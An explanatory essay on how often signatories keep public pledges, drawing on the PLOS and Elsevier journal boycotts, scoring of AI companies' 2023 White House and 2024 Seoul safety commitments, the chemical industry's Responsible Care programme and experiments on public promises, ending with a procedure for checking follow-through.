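Scientists have twice signed mass promises to boycott journals, and we can use their publication records to check what they did next. In autumn 2000, biologists including Michael Eisen and Patrick Brown began circulating an open letter under the name Public Library of Science (PLOS). According to Poynder (2012), signatories promised to write, edit and review only for journals that made their research papers free through public archives within six months, and to cancel personal subscriptions to the rest. The promise took effect in September 2001.

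More than 26,000 people had signed by 31 August, according to a letter from PLOS (2001) to its signatories. Hagan (2001), in *PLoS plans to publish its own journals*, put the number at 27,095 on 5 September. The total eventually reached nearly 34,000, so about a fifth of the signatories joined after the boycott should have begun. An organiser could not have told from this growth whether the earlier signatories were keeping their word.

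In *Time to Overcome Our Fears and Kill Subscription Journals*, Eisen (2012) wrote that he, Brown and a handful of others kept their promise to boycott, but most signatories did not. Colleagues told him that they disliked the system too, but that they or their students needed a paper in a famous journal to get a job. Only a few publishers had changed their policies, so keeping the promise meant giving up most of the journals that mattered for a career. Eisen said of the publishers in Mother Jones' *Steal This Research Paper!*, "They called our bluff." His colleagues at Berkeley had warned him that he would never get tenure if he kept to the boycott. He kept to it and got tenure, though the risk may have been easier to take for a co-founder of a well-known movement than for an unknown postdoc.

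Eisen was disappointed, but he was describing his own observations. *Publication Behaviors of the Signers of the Public Library of Science* (2010) instead checked the publication lists of a sample of American professors who had signed, and found that overall they had kept to the pledge between 2001 and 2007. But it classified journals partly with a database of publishers' rules on whether authors may post copies of their own papers. If it counted a journal as open because the journal allowed this, its test was much easier to meet than the pledge, which required the journal to make the papers free. Neither source gives a follow-through rate that an organiser could use for planning.

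The organisers had also changed the promise. In their letter of 31 August, they acknowledged that the complying journals could not accommodate all the work signatories needed to publish, and they advised anyone who could not use one of those journals to choose the available option that came closest to complying. A biologist who published in a partly open journal that October was therefore breaking the original pledge while following the organisers' advice.

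PLOS became a publisher in 2003, partly to give scientists somewhere respectable to send their papers. When mathematicians began boycotting the publisher Elsevier in 2012, Eisen argued that the boycott's signatories had no excuse for breaking their word, because good alternatives now existed.

*On the Cost of Knowledge* (Heyman, Moors and Storms, 2016) checked whether signatories of the Elsevier boycott kept their promise not to publish in its journals. Nearly 16,000 people had joined the boycott, and over 80% of them had made that promise. The researchers took about 500 of these signatories in chemistry and 500 in psychology, and searched Google Scholar, ResearchGate, personal websites and similar sources for what each had published in the roughly four years since signing.

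| What the signatory had done since signing | Share |
|---|---|
| Published only with other publishers | 37% |
| Published with Elsevier at least once | 23% |
| Published nothing, as far as the researchers could find | 19% |
| The researchers could not identify the person | 21% |

Of the signatories who had published anything, 38% broke the promise. At that rate, an organiser who needs 500 people to keep it would need about 810 signatories who publish. But signatories who write no papers don't take any away from the publisher they boycott. If only the 37% of all signatories who were visibly publishing elsewhere count as participants, the organiser would need about 1,350 signatures.

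Heyman and colleagues thought the 38% figure was probably too harsh. Signatories were in the middle of the author list, where people usually have little say over the choice of journal, 65% of the time in chemistry and 46% in psychology. Some may not have known that Elsevier owned the journal *Cell*. On the other hand, the researchers could not see papers that Elsevier had rejected, and they gave signatories the benefit of the doubt when a paper's submission date was missing. More people may also have broken the pledge after the four years ended.

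The researchers also did not check how often chemists and psychologists who had not signed published with Elsevier, so the 38% rate among signatories does not show whether the pledge worked. Suppose Elsevier publishes a fifth of the papers in a field. A scientist who ignores the boycott and publishes five papers has a 67% chance of placing at least one with Elsevier, so 38% would be a big reduction. If the typical scientist published only two papers, the chance would be 36%, and the boycott would seem to have changed nothing.

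The boycott led several editors to resign and Elsevier to withdraw its support for a bill to restrict public access to research. But Heyman and colleagues estimated that only about 5,000 researchers across all fields were clearly keeping the promise, far too few to deprive a large publisher of papers. They suggested that universities or funders might have to join. In 2015, the association of Dutch universities began asking journal editors to resign, and it soon reached an agreement with Elsevier on open access. A few institutions that pay for subscriptions may have more influence than thousands of individuals who write papers, although this is only one case and critics disliked the deal.

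### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

Companies have made promises that are harder to check than a list of publications. In July 2023, seven AI companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, and labelling AI-generated content.

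*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items. A company got a point for an item if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the item described. Two researchers, working separately, scored every company. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

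| Company | Share of the 30 items |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The 16 companies averaged 53%. They did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Wang and colleagues also give 22.9% for this, but that can't be right if, as they report, eleven companies scored nothing and none scored full marks. The other five could then have earned at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 21%. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where the average was 34% and half the companies scored nothing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

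These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company could have an excellent programme for catching insiders who steal weights and, for good security reasons, say nothing about it. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. But secrecy is unlikely to explain the low score on rewards for reporting flaws, since a company that offers such rewards wants people to know about them.

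Some high scores are equally hard to interpret. The average for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92%, partly because companies without models that generate them got the points automatically. Every company earned the point for reporting its models' capabilities, but these reports also serve as advertising. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The commitment was too vague for the researchers to decide how much the encryption should count against Meta.

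The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the commitments suited the first group's existing business better, not because early signatories are more sincere. The companies that wrote safety reports in 2024 may have been planning to write them before anyone asked. To find out whether a promise changed anything, a checker has to know what each company was doing before it signed. The researchers recommend that companies publish a comparison of their practices before and after signing within about six months of joining.

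### The Seoul commitments had a deadline

The next major promise was easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company had to explain in its framework which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to posing them. Four more companies joined later, making 20.

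Twelve of the 20 published a framework. Anthropic and OpenAI had done so in 2023, and Google DeepMind a few days before the Seoul summit. Magic and Naver published theirs in the summer of 2024. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI followed in early 2025, most of them close to the deadline. xAI published a draft and promised a revised version within three months, but took about six.

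Twelve of the 20 companies (60%) published a framework, but at least three of the twelve had done so before they promised to. Of the companies that had no published framework when they signed, only about half went on to publish one. Still, the burst of frameworks around the Paris summit is better evidence of influence than anything in the White House scores, because a company that had planned to publish anyway would have had less reason to choose that month.

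Publishing a framework is also easier than publishing a good one. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost none of the frameworks quantified how much risk the company would accept, or clearly specified which model capabilities would make it pause development.

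The criteria were stricter than the Seoul text, so a score of 20% does not mean that a company broke 80% of its promise. Even a thorough framework does not show that the company follows it. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. A checker should save the framework as it stood when the company signed, and compare the company's conduct with both that version and the current one. AI Lab Watch recommends that companies distinguish their plans from binding commitments. Without that distinction, a company can describe any broken promise as a change of plan.

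### When members did worse than outsiders

The chemical industry has a longer record of voluntary commitments, and researchers studying it had the comparison group that the AI studies lack. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later the American industry's trade association started Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that all its members had to adopt. Members that ignored the codes faced no explicit penalty in the programme's early years.

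King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the members with other chemical companies. They could do this because US law required factories to report their toxic emissions whether or not they belonged to the programme. They found that members were improving more slowly than non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) compared similar plants inside and outside the programme between 1988 and 2001, and estimated that membership had raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

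A checker who looked only at members could easily have missed this. Suppose member companies cut their emissions from 100 to 80 while non-members cut theirs from 60 to 42. The members can truthfully announce a 20% reduction, even though non-members achieved 30% without promising anything.

Membership may have protected companies from criticism and so reduced the pressure to improve. Companies with poor records also had the most to gain from sharing a respectable label. Either problem could arise with an AI pledge, particularly a mild one that every large developer signs. The companies' promise to hire external auditors would help only if a bad report had consequences for the company, such as publication or the loss of a contract.

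Comparing signatories with non-signatories will also be harder for AI than it was for chemicals. A checker can measure a factory's emissions, but there is no agreed way to measure how carefully a company tests its models, and developers outside a pledge have little reason to share that information. Laws that require every large developer to report incidents or safety tests would provide data on both groups, as the emissions law did for Responsible Care.

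### Does a cheap signature use up goodwill?

Some people worry that signing a pledge makes people less likely to do anything harder, because they feel they have already helped. Others think that a public signature makes people want to live up to it. Experiments support both views.

Kristofferson, White and Peloza (2014), in *The Nature of Slacktivism*, gave people small ways to show support for a cause, such as wearing a poppy for war veterans or signing a petition, and then asked them for something more demanding. Those who had shown their support publicly helped less afterwards than those who had done so privately. The researchers argued that a public gesture satisfies the wish to look good, whereas a private one reminds people of what they care about. The difference depended partly on how closely people connected the cause with their own values.

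Public promises did better in two other experiments. Pallak and Cummings (1976) asked homeowners in Iowa to save energy. Those who agreed to let the researchers publish their names used less natural gas than those who were promised anonymity. In *Commitment and Behavior Change* (Baca-Motes, Brown and colleagues, 2013), a hotel asked guests at check-in to promise to reuse their towels. Guests who made this specific promise and received a lapel pin to mark it were over 25% more likely to hang up at least one towel for reuse.

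A poppy and a hotel pin are both small public badges, so visibility alone can't explain the different results. The hotel guests had promised to reuse their towels, and the researchers measured whether they did. A guest who then dropped a towel on the floor had plainly broken a promise. The people with poppies had promised nothing, and the later request to donate was new to them, so they could refuse and still feel consistent.

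On this reading, an open letter is closer to the poppy, and an organiser should not expect signing one to make people much more likely to join a later walkout. A pledge is closer to the towel promise if it commits signatories to a specific act, such as "I will not work on a model that has failed the company's own safety tests", rather than to a general position such as "I support responsible development".

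None of the people in these experiments risked much. A guest loses nothing by reusing a towel, whereas the PLOS letter shows that people can break a specific, public promise when keeping it might damage their careers. The wording of an AI pledge may therefore improve follow-through on easy promises and matter much less for hard ones. An organiser could run a simple test of this with signatories who agree to have their names published either immediately or a month later, choosing at random which half to publish first. Both groups would promise the same small first step, such as raising a safety concern at the next project review, and the organiser would compare how many in each group took it.

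### A procedure for checking

The organiser should write the checking rules before anyone signs, because afterwards everyone involved will have a reason to prefer lenient ones. The table applies the same five rules to the companies' promise to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to an imaginary pledge by researchers to stop work on a training run.

| | Companies hiring auditors | Researchers stopping work |
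|---|---|---|
| Observable act | The auditor confirms that it has a contract and access to the company's models | The researcher is on leave or doing other work |
| Date | 31 December 2026 | The first working day of the stoppage, and again two weeks later |
| Baseline | Which companies already had such an auditor before the accord | Who was working on the run in the week before |
| Comparison group | Developers outside the accord, such as Microsoft and Amazon | Colleagues in similar jobs who did not sign |
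| People or companies that leave | A company that quits the accord has not kept the promise | The organiser counts people who changed jobs separately |

Someone other than the signatory should be able to confirm the promised act. A company's announcement that it "works with independent experts" would not be enough, because it could refer to a single meeting. Researchers are harder to check, since an outsider can't see who is working on a training run. The organiser may have to rely on researchers' own reports and, where possible, compare them with what two or three colleagues saw. People who broke the promise are probably less likely to reply, so the organiser should calculate the share of signatories who kept it twice, once leaving out those who did not reply and once counting them all as having broken it.

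Checking a random sample of signatories is often enough. If 60 out of 100 have acted, the rate for a list of 834 is probably between 51% and 69%, or about 425 to 575 signatories. That range is too wide to show whether 500 signatories have acted, but a sample of this size would quickly reveal if only 30% had.

If the baseline shows that four of the six companies already had an auditor before the accord, at most two can have hired one because of it. If Microsoft and Amazon, in the comparison group, also hire auditors that winter, customers or new laws may explain all the hiring. With so few companies, the comparison can only suggest whether the accord had an effect, so the checker should also ask each company when it decided to hire an auditor and look for documents that confirm the date.

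Publishing each company's results adds a mild penalty, which Responsible Care lacked. The organiser should publish only totals for individuals. A list of researchers who broke their promise would discourage people from signing the next pledge, and a list of those who kept it would help an employer that wanted to punish them.

The rule for leavers can change the result more than any other. Suppose 100 people are on the list when a pledge takes effect. Sixty do what they promised, 20 don't, and 20 withdraw once they see what it will involve. If the organiser leaves out the 20 who withdrew, the follow-through rate is 75%. If the organiser includes them, it is 60%, which is the figure to use when planning the next pledge, because some of its signatories will withdraw too. People who withdrew before the pledge took effect should not count, since they were never bound by it. Someone who resigned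 from the company is harder to classify. They have stopped working on the training run, but the organiser would have to ask whether they left because of the pledge or because a rival offered them more money to work on another training run.
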